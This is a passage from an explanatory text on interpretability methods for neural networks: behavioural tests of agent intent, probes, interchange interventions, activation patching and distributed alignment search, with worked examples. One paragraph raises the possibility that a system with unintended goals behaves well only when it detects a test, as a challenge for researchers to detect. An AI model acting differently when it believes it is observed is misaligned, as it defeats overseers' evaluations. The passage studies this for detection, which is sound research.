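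An observer usually doesn't know an agent's utility, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, in which the observer guarantees the outcome and sees whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent would choose the best policy under every possible intervention and would prefer one policy to another only when the preferred policy does strictly better.

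In CoinRun, this means putting the coin directly in front of the agent. The agent trained with coins at the end of the level still runs to the end, so it did not intend to get the coin. When the agent was trained with varied coin positions, it takes the coin and stops heading for the end, which implies that it did intend to get the coin. These conclusions fit the experiments, though putting the coin in front of the agent doesn't quite guarantee that the agent gets it, since the agent still has to touch it. Ward and colleagues also point out that they tested only whether the coin was a sufficient reason by itself. A complete test would need to try combinations of outcomes, and there are more than a million combinations for just twenty outcomes.

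The researchers applied the same test to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 intended to get the user to seek help.

### When observer and agent have different causal models

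The behavioural test assumes that the observer's causal model matches the one that guides the agent. Ward and colleagues use a standard philosophical case to show how this assumption can fail. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. "The pedestrian dies" and "the uncle dies" may be one variable in an observer's model, but they are two in Louis's, and he intended neither when he lost control of the car.

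Something similar may have happened in another of their tests. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and said they already knew how to make it. Since guaranteeing the user's knowledge changed the behaviour, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to give the user that knowledge. But the model may not have connected the French text with the explosive until the user named it. Or it may have made the connection already, and the added sentence shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. The outputs fit both explanations. Adding a sentence to a prompt is also a poor intervention, because it can change much more than the variable the observer wants to fix.

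*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows how much an observer can predict without knowing the agent's model, provided the agent maximises expected utility and is right about the effects of its decisions in the setting where it was observed. Its example is a medical system that chooses between treatments A and B for patients whose health also depends on blood pressure. The paper constructs two causal models that agree on everything anyone has observed. In both, A leaves two in five patients healthy, B leaves three in five healthy, and blood pressure readings follow the same pattern.

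Now a second drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at one value. In one model, B then works for four patients in five and A for only one in five. In the other, A works for four in five and B for two in five. The system will prescribe B if it has learned the first model and A if it has learned the second, but its past behaviour cannot show which it has learned. An observer can conclude only that, in the system's model, B's success rate is between 40 percentage points lower and 80 points higher than A's. These limits tend to be narrower if the intervention sets a value that was already common in the observed data, and they also narrow if the observer has seen the system in more than one setting.

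This calculation assumes that the observer knows what the system is maximising. If it has learned an unknown proxy for health, past behaviour places no limit on what it will do under the new drug. If the observer can assume that the proxy registers "healthy" in at least 90 percent of the cases where the patient is healthy, past behaviour does set limits, of 64 points worse and 82 points better, but the observer still can't rule out either treatment. This is the most serious limitation when the question is what a system tracks, because the observer is trying to find out whether the system follows the object or a proxy.

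Behaviour sometimes reveals more of the agent's model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives an algorithm that recovers an agent's predictions about its environment from its policy. The recovered model is more accurate for agents that succeed at longer sequences of goals. The accuracy guarantee is trivial for agents that pursue only one-step goals, so the method is little help with something like the car-park barrier.

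### A language model on a grid

One response to these limits is to combine behavioural tests with examining the system's internals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model that anyone can download. The model received a maze as text, with the whole grid visible, and chose one step at a time towards a goal square. In the main test, it ran ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and from empty to densely walled.

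The share of steps on a shortest path fell from 97.3 percent on the smallest grids to 78.7 percent on the largest. The researchers then reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped start and goal. None of these changes made a significant difference, which counts against hypotheses such as "the model prefers to go right", the rule that had fitted the CoinRun agent.

Adding a key changed the model's behaviour. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong steps were towards the key. On grids with two equally short paths, one of which had a useless key on it, the model took the key in 67.3 percent of runs. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean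 progress in games. The goal square explains most of the behaviour, but a causal model without a variable for the key would leave out the key's systematic influence.

Next, the researchers trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. A small neural network probe identified the contents of about 70 percent of squares, while a linear probe identified 39.1 percent on the 11 × 11 grids. The decoded maps were blurred, but on average they placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions. Of the steps that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9 percent were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many errors came from a faulty internal map rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

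That conclusion needs caution. A map with random errors of the same size would also make some wrong steps look right, so the 57.9 percent means little unless it is compared with the result for such a map. Across all steps, the decoded map also predicted the model's choices slightly less well than the real grid did (82.5 percent against about 87 percent).

The researchers also used a probe to predict the model's upcoming moves. It predicted the next step correctly 41.5 percent of the time just before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.5 percent of the time afterwards, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. For the next five steps together, the best result was 7.3 percent, from activations recorded before the reasoning. Random guessing would get 0.1 percent, but this baseline is easy to beat because a path through a maze often continues in the same direction. Unlike the next step,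 the map became harder to decode after the reasoning, with accuracy falling from 75 to 60 percent.

These results show what an observer can read from the activations. When the researchers overwrote activations in a single layer at the positions where their probes had worked, the model's choices did not change. The choices changed only when the researchers overwrote all layers at once, either at the text of the grid or immediately before the answer. The decoded map may still contribute to the choice of step, but the study does not establish that it does.

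### Causes that behaviour cannot separate

Behavioural tests can refute a hypothesis decisively, as the moved coin did, but they are much weaker at confirming one. The CoinRun agent that learned to reach coins anywhere might compute the coin's position, or only the direction of the nearest round yellow patch. Testing it with a different yellow object would distinguish these hypotheses. Other hypotheses, like the causal models of the price task, may differ only in their intermediate steps, in which case no input will distinguish them.

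Even when a separating input exists, it can be hard to produce, because it may occur only after the agent has been acting for a while. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a small world where it could also pick up shields for protection against monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In longer tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed at the expense of apples, a problem that would not have been visible in the first 25 steps.

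Researchers also cannot safely create some inputs, such as a real emergency. They can simulate one, but the test is only as good as the simulation is realistic, and a capable system may respond to the difference. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with unintended goals could behave well whenever doing so serves those goals. If it behaves well only when it detects a test, exposing it requires a situation that it does not take for a test, and researchers may be unable to stage one convincingly. They can, however, change the state inside the network that would carry the information that it is being tested.

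## Swapping internal states between two inputs

An interchange intervention replaces a state inside a network with the value that state took when the same network processed a second input. The replacement comes from a real run because most combinations of activations never occur on real inputs, and the network's reaction to them may reveal little about how it normally works. In the car park, an engineer could store the suspected "car present" state while a car is waiting, then insert it while the entrance is empty. If the state plays the suspected role, the barrier lifts with no car there.

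### The procedure and its score

In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues explain the procedure with a network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. The observer's model first adds i and j to get a sum S, then adds k. The observer suspects that a group of units in the network, L, holds S. The base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 6.

1. Run the network on the source input and store the activations of L.
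2. Run the network on the base input, but overwrite L with the stored activations and compute everything downstream from them.
3. Make the same swap in the observer's model. S is 9 on the source input, so set S to 9 in the base run, which gives 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Compare the network's output with 12.

Without the swap, the answers are 6 for the base and 15 for the source, so the network is unlikely to return 12 by accident. An output of 6 would mean that L had no effect, and 15 would suggest that L already held the finished total. The toy adding network described earlier fails this test. Its output copies only one of its three hidden states, so inserting the source's i + j leaves its answer at 6.

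One pair is weak evidence, so researchers repeat the swap over a set D of base and source inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

IIA = (number of pairs in D for which M(b; L ← s) = M\*(b; V ← s)) ÷ (number of pairs in D)

M(b; L ← s) is the network's output on base b with L fixed at its value on source s. M\*(b; V ← s) is the output of the observer's model on b with variable V fixed at its value on s. The equals sign means the outputs agree by whatever standard suits the task, as *PLOT* (2026) notes.

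If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is the share of inputs on which the network and the observer's model give the same answer. This agreement can be almost perfect even when the model mispredicts the results of swaps between different inputs. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studied networks that solve a puzzle with images of handwritten digits. Some of the networks relied on the colour of the ink instead of the digits. They scored 100 percent on new images of the usual kind, in which the ink was never misleading, but the intended causal model mispredicted 52 percent of low-cost interventions on their internal states. The paper also proves that, for any causal model an observer chooses, some network will fit all the input-output records, however many there are, and still depart from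 the model on at least 36 percent of these interventions.

IIA is limited because it compares only final outputs and ignores the variables, rules and arrows of the observer's model, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out. Papers can also count successes differently. *PLOT* scores each variable separately, while *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) counts a pair as a success only if the swap works for every variable in the observer's model. The stricter score can't be higher than the score of the worst variable, so readers need to know which kind a paper reports.

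### What a perfect match means

The equation criticized in the forum post on causal abstraction defines a relation called exact transformation. The small model M\* is an exact transformation of the network M if, for every intervention that ω covers, intervening on M and translating the result with τ gives the same values as translating the intervention with ω and applying it to M\*. Any what-if statement about those interventions that is true in the small model is then true of the network. The definition also requires that if one intervention on the network includes another, the translation of the first includes the translation of the second.

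This definition puts few limits on the translations. Constructive abstraction is a stricter version that assigns each variable X of the observer's model its own group of network variables, Π_X. The groups may not overlap, and the observer ignores network variables outside them. For each group, a function π_X turns the group's activations into a value of X. Combining these functions gives τ and ω, and M\* is a constructive abstraction of M if the result is an exact transformation. Geiger and colleagues prove in *Causal Abstraction* that every translation of this kind consists of ignoring some variables, grouping the others, and then treating different activation patterns in a group as the same value.

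The observer usually knows how to translate inputs and outputs, but not what an activation pattern in the middle of the network stands for. Swaps provide that translation. π maps the pattern L has on an input to the value X has on the same input. This fails if two inputs produce the same pattern but different values of X, and L then cannot correspond to X. Patterns that no input produces have no translation. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) likewise suggests that considering only values that actually arise may be more natural for neural networks.

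The result of a swap always depends on the inputs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how a Llama language model does sums, accounts for this by defining an algorithm to be a causal abstraction of the network only with respect to a stated set of input pairs.

### A network small enough to check by hand

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues chose the weights of their same-or-different network by hand, so its structure is known and anyone can try every swap. Let each of the four inputs be 0 or 1. The observer's model has two intermediate variables and an answer:

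B₁ = 1 if x₁ = x₂, B₂ = 1 if x₃ = x₄, C = 1 if B₁ = B₂

Each variable is 0 otherwise, and C = 1 means "yes, both pairs show the same relation".

To follow the network, write d₁ for |x₁ − x₂| and d₂ for |x₃ − x₄|, so that 0 means a pair matches and 1 means it differs. The first row of hidden units computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and ReLU(x₄ − x₃). The first two add up to d₁ and the last two to d₂. The second row computes ReLU(d₁ − d₂), ReLU(d₂ − d₁), d₁ and d₂, and the output is

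Y = ReLU(|d₁ − d₂| − 0.99d₁ − 0.99d₂)

The observer reads an output of 0 as "yes" and anything above 0 as "no". If both pairs match, every term is 0, so the answer is "yes". If only one pair matches, Y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the answer is "no". If neither pair matches, the expression in brackets is −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0, so the answer is "yes".

The minus signs correct a misprint. The paper lists both 0.99 entries in its last weight matrix as positive, which would give 1.98 when both pairs differ and make the network wrongly answer "no". The network works only if it subtracts these terms. The longer version of the example in *Causal Abstraction* subtracts the corresponding terms in its output formula.

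With (1, 0, 1, 1) as the base, the first pair differs and the second matches, so Y = 0.01 and the answer is "no". In the source (1, 1, 0, 0), both pairs match, so both of the first pair's units are 0. Inserting those two zeros into the base run makes d₁ zero, so Y becomes 0 and the answer changes to "yes". In the observer's model, the same swap changes B₁ from 0 to 1. B₂ is already 1, so C becomes 1, which matches the "yes".

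The 16 possible inputs give 256 ordered pairs of base and source. The prediction is right for all of them, because the first two units affect the rest of the network only through their sum, which equals the source's d₁ after the swap. The same argument applies to the second pair of units and to the 4,096 cases in which B₁ and B₂ come from two different sources. The observer's model is therefore a constructive abstraction of the network on binary inputs. This does not hold for arbitrary numbers, because the network wrongly outputs "no" when both pairs differ but one difference is more than 199 times the other.

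### What a wrong match scores

Suppose the observer had matched B₁ to the first unit alone, ReLU(x₁ − x₂). This unit is 1 for the pair (1, 0) and 0 for the other three pairs. A value of 0 would have to mean both "match" and "differ", so the translation fails before any swap. The translation's IIA is still well above zero. After the swap, the first unit comes from the source, while the second, ReLU(x₂ − x₁), keeps its value from the base. The network treats the first pair as different if either unit is positive, and the prediction is right when this agrees with whether the source's first pair differs.

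| First pair in the base | Source (0, 0) | Source (1, 1) | Source (1, 0) | Source (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | right | right | right | wrong |
| (1, 1) | right | right | right | wrong |
| (1, 0) | right | right | right | wrong |
| (0, 1) | wrong | wrong | right | right |

Eleven of the 16 combinations are right. The second pairs don't affect the count, since any mistake about the first pair reverses the answer whether or not the second pair matches. Over all 256 pairs of inputs, the IIA is therefore 176/256, or 11/16, compared with 1 for the right match. With (0, 1) in the base and (1, 0) in the source, both units are positive at once. No input produces that pattern, but the network happens to handle it correctly.

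A score of 11/16 sounds respectable until it is set against a unit that has no effect at all. Swapping such a unit leaves the answer as it was, which is the right prediction whenever the two first pairs show the same relation, or half the time. To deal with this, Geiger and colleagues concentrated in their 2021 paper on what they call impactful pairs, for which the swap should change the answer. Half of the pairs are impactful here, and they separate the candidates much better:

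| Internal variable matched to B₁ | IIA on all pairs | IIA on impactful pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both first-pair units | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) alone | 11/16 | 1/2 |
| The second-row unit equal to d₁ | 5/8 | 1/4 |
| A unit with no effect | 1/2 | 0 |

The unit equal to d₁ is the most instructive failure. A probe could read from it without error whether the first pair matches, and the network's output depends on it directly. But the comparison of the two pairs also affects the output through the other units in that row, which keep their old values when only this one changes. A state can therefore be readable by a probe and used by the network without playing the role of the variable it seems to represent.

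### The same test on a trained network

Nobody knows in advance which location in a trained network matches which variable in a causal model, so the observer has to try many pairings. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues did this with BERT, a language model from 2018. They had trained it further to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One of their causal models has a variable for the relation between the objects of the two sentences, such as "odd idea" in one and "idea" in the other. To test a location in BERT, they copied its state from one sentence pair into the same location while BERT processed another pair, then checked whether the judgment changed as logic required.

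The experiments covered dozens of locations for each variable and, at each one, every ordered pair among 1,000 examples. At the best location, in the fourth of BERT's twelve layers, every swap within a set of 383 examples worked in both directions. In a weaker network that had failed to learn the task, the largest such set for the same variable had 7 examples. Probes could read the relation at nearly every location tried in BERT, but swaps succeeded at only a few, so the swaps were much more informative about where BERT uses the relation.

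The evidence for this exact variable is less clear. The researchers also tested variables with one word added or with one or two words removed, and none did better. But the variable that added the subject noun of the first sentence reached 372 examples, only 11 fewer than the original. BERT may combine the words of the object at that location, but such a small difference doesn't rule out that the subject noun is also involved.

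### Patching and mediation

Many researchers call the swap activation patching, though some papers also use this name for inserting zeros, noise or other artificial values. *Causal Abstraction* proposes using "activation patching" for any change to a network's hidden states and "interchange intervention" for a swap with a value from another input. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) says the practice comes from two lines of research, causal abstraction and causal mediation analysis. Vig and colleagues brought causal mediation analysis to language models in 2020 to trace gender bias.

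Mediation analysis asks how much of a cause's effect passes through some intermediate variable Z. Suppose the input changes from x to x′, and Y is the output. The analysis distinguishes three effects:

Total effect = Y(x′) − Y(x)

Indirect effect = Y(x, with Z at its value on x′) − Y(x)

Direct effect = Y(x′, with Z at its value on x) − Y(x)

An interchange intervention with base x and source x′ measures the indirect effect. In the hand-built network, suppose Z is the two first-pair units and the input changes from (1, 0, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 0, 1). Exactly one pair matches in each input, so the output stays at 0.01 and the total effect is zero. But the indirect effect is −0.01, because changing only the first-pair units makes both pairs match. The direct effect is also −0.01, because changing everything else makes both pairs differ. Either change alone would turn "no" into "yes", but together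 they cancel, so the total effect doesn't reveal either one.

If the indirect effect through Z equals the total effect for every change of input, Z is a complete mediator, and the observer can describe the network as a chain from input to Z to output. This is a much weaker claim than a match with an algorithm, because it shows where the influence passes without showing what Z represents. For example, a whole layer through which all information must pass is always a complete mediator, whatever the network computes.

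The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) separate the two uses in the same way. In one part of the competition, participants searched for the components responsible for a behaviour, and succeeded if patching everything else made little difference. In the other, they had to find a component that plays the role of a given variable, so that changing either has the same effect.

Path patching traces an effect along one connection. The researcher runs the network on the base input with a "sender" set to its value on the source, holds other chosen units at their base values, and records the resulting value of a later "receiver". In a second run on the base input, the researcher changes only the receiver, setting it to the recorded value. In the hand-built network, suppose the base is (1, 0, 1, 1) and the source is (1, 1, 0, 0), as before, and the sender is the two first-pair units.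 If the receiver is the unit that computes ReLU(d₁ − d₂), the output falls from 0.01 to 0 and the answer becomes "yes". If it is the unit equal to d₁, the output rises to 1 and the answer remains "no". Swapping the sender outright would not have revealed that the two paths push the output in opposite directions.

### Which inputs to pair

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists what a patching experiment needs: a "clean" input on which the behaviour occurs, a "corrupted" one on which it doesn't, a place to patch and a measure of the result. It recommends that the corrupted input remove the relevant information and change as little else as possible. If an engineer inserts the state from a car at noon into the run on an empty entrance at midnight, the barrier may lift because the state carries information about brightness. Using two pictures taken at noon rules out that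 explanation. If the car's headlights are on, they could still explain the result, so the engineer also needs to test an unlit car and a pair of lamps without a car.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a drawback of close pairs with an example from grammar. To find the neurons that make a language model continue "The key" with "is" rather than "are", a researcher can replace some of the model's internal states with those from its run on "The keys". The inputs differ only in whether the noun is singular or plural, so any effect is easy to interpret. But the test reveals only neurons that respond to this contrast and misses others that the model needs for the task.

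Different contrasts between the two inputs can test different tasks. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) studied multiple-choice questions using two kinds of altered prompt. One changed the symbol that labels the correct option, and the other changed that option's content. A component that matters for choosing the right content may not matter for finding its symbol, so researchers who claim that a component "answers the question" should state which contrast they used.

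Language models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and patching position by position requires two prompts with the same number of tokens. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which examines how models cope with damaged text, therefore patched only prompts with replaced or misspelt words, and excluded pairs whose token counts differed. Its patching results don't cover prompts with missing or added words.

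### Which value to insert

The swap can go in either direction. Inserting the corrupted value into a clean run tests whether the original state is necessary for the behaviour. Inserting the clean value into a corrupted run tests whether that state is enough to restore the behaviour. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying networks that score answers by how much people would like them, calls these noising and denoising. It takes its input pairs from the training data, which already contain a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt.

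The two directions can give opposite results. If the barrier lifts when either of two units is active, and a car activates both, then switching one off while a car is there changes nothing, so neither unit seems necessary. But inserting either unit's active value into the run on an empty entrance lifts the barrier. If the barrier instead needs both units, switching one off keeps it down, while inserting one unit's active value alone doesn't lift it. A researcher who tries only one direction can therefore miss a cause.

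Many experiments insert an artificial value instead of one from a chosen second input. The simplest is zero. Mueller and colleagues point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation, although people often treat it as removing the information. In the hand-built network, zero in both first-pair units means that the pair matches, while setting them to their average over all inputs, 0.25 each, makes the network always treat the pair as different. Either replacement reduces accuracy to 50 percent, but the errors fall on opposite halves of the inputs, so the drop in accuracy shows that the units matter but not what they represent.

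Another way to corrupt a prompt is to add random noise to its tokens. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares this with replacing a word. One clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which GPT-2 XL should continue with "Paris". Zhang and Nanda either added noise to the tokens of the name or replaced it with "The Colosseum", then restored clean activations in five neighbouring layers at a time. With noise, the effect of restoring activations had a clear peak around the sixteenth layer, which agrees with earlier work on where such models retrieve facts. With the replaced name, the peak was much less pronounced, and the highest value under noise was two to five times as large. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, replacement gave the clearer results.

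Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism under study. They tested this on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". One component in the first layer of a smaller GPT-2 normally helps by detecting that "John" has occurred twice. When noise was added, the component appeared to harm performance. Its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared, so the experiment was measuring a damaged component. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" gives another ordinary sentence and did not produce this anomaly. They therefore recommend replacement, and the evidence supports this at least where a suitable second input exists.

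### How to measure the effect

IIA counts only whether the final answer is as predicted. Patching studies often use a graded measure, such as the probability of the correct answer. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the difference between the logits of two answers. Measuring probability can miss components that work against the correct answer, because a probability near zero can hardly fall further. Earlier work had identified two such components in the John and Mary task. When the second input was made by replacing words in the first, the probability measure detected only one of them, while the logit difference detected both.

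Researchers usually rescale the result. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of models that read values from bar charts, uses

R = (M_p − M_c) ÷ (M_o − M_c)

Each M is the log probability of the original answer minus that of the altered one. The subscripts stand for the original run (o), the run on the altered chart (c) and the patched run (p). R is 1 if the patch fully restores the original preference and 0 if it has no effect. The study scores the complete answer because a number can span several tokens and both answers may start with the same one.

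A graded measure can detect an effect that IIA misses. When the path through d₁ raised the hand-built network's output from 0.01 to 1, the answer was "no" before and after, so IIA would record only a failed prediction. A graded measure would also show that the output moved away from "yes". But a patch can raise R without changing any answer, and then the observer's model has still predicted the behaviour wrongly.

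All of these measures depend on swapping the right units. In the hand-built network, each comparison has two units of its own. When Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the same task, it learned to generalise, but they found no set of hidden units that matched the algorithm. They found a match only after rotating the space of activations, using a method called distributed alignment search.

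## Searching for a variable spread over many neurons

Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own neuron. The next layer takes weighted sums of neurons, so it can read a variable from a mixture of them as easily as from one, and training does little to separate variables. Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on computational explanation, describe this as a central lesson of neural network research in the 1980s. Gradient descent, which trains a network through many small changes to its weights, tends to produce overlapping codes in which each neuron contributes to several variables.

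In the car-park network, one neuron might respond strongly to a car and weakly to daylight, while another does the reverse. Copying either neuron's activation from one run to another transfers part of both variables. Copying both activations transfers both variables in full, so no choice of neurons transfers "car present" alone.

An alignment map avoids this problem by re-describing the activations at some place in the network as a new list of coordinates. The map must be an invertible function, so that the original activations can be recovered. A researcher applies the map to the base and source activations, replaces some of the base's coordinates with the source's, and applies the inverse map to get ordinary activations, from which the network continues. The remaining coordinates keep their base values and may hold other variables or activity that doesn't affect the task. *Addressing divergent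 representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) sets aside a separate group of coordinates for activity that doesn't affect the task.

### Two neurons and a rotation

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this works with a network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons. It answers "true" only if both inputs are 1:

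H₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, H₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, Output = H₁ + H₂ − 1.8

The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the weights rotate the input by that angle. An output above zero counts as "true".

| Input (x₁, x₂) | H₁ | H₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
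| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

The observer's model stores the first input in the variable V₁ and the second in V₂, and it answers "true" if both are 1. Suppose the observer matches V₁ to H₁, with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Swapping V₁ makes both variables 1, so the model predicts "true". In the network, H₁ becomes 0.60 and H₂ stays at 0.94, which gives an output of −0.26, or "false".

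Matching V₂ to H₂ also fails. With (1, 1) as the base and (0, 1) as the source, V₂ is 1 in both, so the answer should stay "true". But the swap lowers H₂ from 1.28 to 0.94, and the output is again −0.26. Each of these matches fails on only one of the 16 possible pairs, so a score of 15/16 does not mean that the observer has found the variable. A test limited to impactful pairs would miss the H₂ mistake, because the swap should change nothing in that pair.

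Now rotate the hidden state back by 20 degrees:

Y₁ = 0.94H₁ + 0.34H₂, Y₂ = −0.34H₁ + 0.94H₂

Y₁ equals the first input and Y₂ the second. Swapping the source's Y₁ into the base (0, 1) gives (1, 1). Rotating this back gives H₁ = 0.60 and H₂ = 1.28, the network's ordinary state for (1, 1), and the answer is "true", as predicted. All 16 swaps work because each one produces the state that belongs to some real input. The network therefore has the hypothesised structure, but in the coordinates Y₁ and Y₂ rather than H₁ and H₂, where the observer had looked for it.

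### Learning the rotation

In this example the weights reveal the right rotation. In a trained network nobody knows it in advance, and trying every rotation is impossible. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same paper, learns it by gradient descent:

1. Choose a variable V in the observer's model, a place in the network (a layer and, in a language model, a token position) and a number of coordinates, k.
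2. Draw pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, swap V in the observer's model and record the answer that results, y\*.
3. Start with a random rotation. Run the network on each base input with k of the rotated coordinates set to their values on the source, and compute how far its answers are from y\*.
4. Adjust the rotation to reduce this error, leaving the network's own weights as they are, and repeat.
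5. Measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

The error in step 3 is usually the cross-entropy loss, summed over the training pairs:

Loss(R) = −Σ log p(y\* | b; Y ← s)

Here p is the probability the network gives to y\* after the swap on base b, and Y is the set of k chosen coordinates. A pair adds about 0.1 to the loss if p is 0.9, and about 4.6 if p is 0.01. IIA would not work as a training target because it depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong, so it does not reflect small improvements.

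Researchers need only the k directions that they swap, not the whole rotation. If these directions are the columns of a matrix R, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the new state is

h = h_b + R Rᵀ(h_s − h_b)

where h_b and h_s are the network's states on the base and the source. Rᵀ measures how far the two states differ along the chosen directions, and R converts that difference into changes to individual neurons. Everything at right angles to those directions keeps its base value.

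DAS and probes both learn directions in activation space from examples. A probe succeeds if it can read the variable, but DAS succeeds only if changing the state along its directions changes the output as the observer's model predicts. The search depends on the hypothesis through y\*, so comparing two causal models requires running it once for each.

The number k can be as low as one. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses a single direction for each variable. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes training a separate rotation for each of several values of k and keeping the one that gives the best results. This takes a lot of compute in a large model, because a full search with a state of 1,024 numbers would need 1,024 training runs at every place tested.

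Wu and colleagues developed a version called Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the rotation. They list the rotated coordinates in order and give each variable a stretch of the list between two movable boundaries, b₁ and b₂. Coordinate number i then gets a weight

m_i = σ((i − b₁)/β) × σ((b₂ − i)/β)

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The weight is close to 1 well inside the stretch and close to 0 well outside it. Each new coordinate is a blend, with a share m_i from the source and the rest from the base, so a small shift of a boundary changes the output slightly and gradient descent can tell which way to move it. During training, the researchers gradually lower β, which sharpens the edges of the stretch, and for the final test they set every weight to exactly 0 or 1.

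If the boundaries close completely, the search has found no causal role for that place in the network. In the runs that succeeded on Alpaca, each variable ended up with 5 to 10 percent of the coordinates, and accuracy stayed steady as the stretch between the boundaries shrank.

### Equality in a trained network

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a network trained to do the same-or-different task. They represented each object by a random vector. The network had three layers of ReLU units and made no errors on objects that were not in its training data. They compared three causal models that all solve the task. The first computes whether each pair matches, the second computes this only for the first pair, and the third stores the identity of the first object and does everything else in the last step.

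For the model with both equality relations, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer, with eight rotated coordinates for each relation. Together the two sets filled the whole layer of 16 neurons, but even one coordinate for each relation gave 0.88. A search through groups of neighbouring neurons reached at most 0.60, and the neuron-aligned match closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73. The 0.60 is uncertain because the paper prints the same nine scores for this search in its tables for two quite different tasks, which looks like a copying error. But the comparison with 0.73 is enough to show that the rotation mattered.

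The DAS scores are the best of three runs, and the researchers measured them on the pairs they had used to train the rotation. This makes them weaker evidence than scores on new pairs would be, but the rival models had the same advantage. The model that stores the first object scored at most 0.52 in the first layer, which is about chance. In the second layer the score for both relations fell to 0.67 or less, and in the third it was close to chance, presumably because the network had by then combined the two relations into an answer.

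A set of coordinates that seems to represent "the first pair matches" might instead contain the two objects, which later layers then compare. To check this, the researchers trained a second rotation that looked for the identity of the first object inside the coordinates DAS had found. This rotation scored about 0.5, so the network seems to have stored the relation without the objects.

The same check had a different outcome in BERT. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another when they differ in a single word, as in "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". A negation reverses the relation. DAS found a perfect match in the ninth layer for a causal model with two variables, one for negation and one for whether the first word entails the second. But the second rotation split the entailment variable into the identities of the two words, with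 an IIA of 0.98. The layer was therefore storing the two words, although the perfect score alone would have suggested that BERT had already computed the relation between them.

### Checking prices in Alpaca

Alpaca, the language model that determines whether a price lies between two bounds, has a state of 4,096 numbers at every token, so the rotation matrix has 16.8 million entries. Wu and colleagues used Boundless DAS to look for the variables of their four causal models in seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. The best IIA was 0.90 for the causal model that checks only the lower bound as an intermediate step, 0.86 for the one that checks both bounds, 0.72 for the interval model and 0.70 for the midpoint model.

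An IIA above Alpaca's own accuracy of 85 percent is possible because a swap sometimes corrects one of Alpaca's mistakes. The difference between 0.90 and 0.86 does not favour the simpler causal model, since the second one contains the same lower-bound check and finding two variables at once is harder than finding one. The checks in the two successful causal models also had a clear pattern of locations. They appeared around the tenth layer shortly after the price, and later at the final token, while many other locations scored near zero. For the midpoint and the interval, some locations stood out, such as the final token, but every location scored above zero.

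A learned rotation might fit quirks of the examples used to train it, so the researchers kept the rotation and changed the examples. They trained it on a prompt with bounds of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars, then tested it on bounds of 2.51 and 5.51 dollars. The best IIA went from 0.94 to 0.95. It was 0.83 both when they put irrelevant text before the question and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". Changing the answer words mattered mainly in the last few layers at the final token, where the model is already preparing to output a particular word. This is good evidence that the variable is a general yes-or-no check, not one tied to a single interval or output word.

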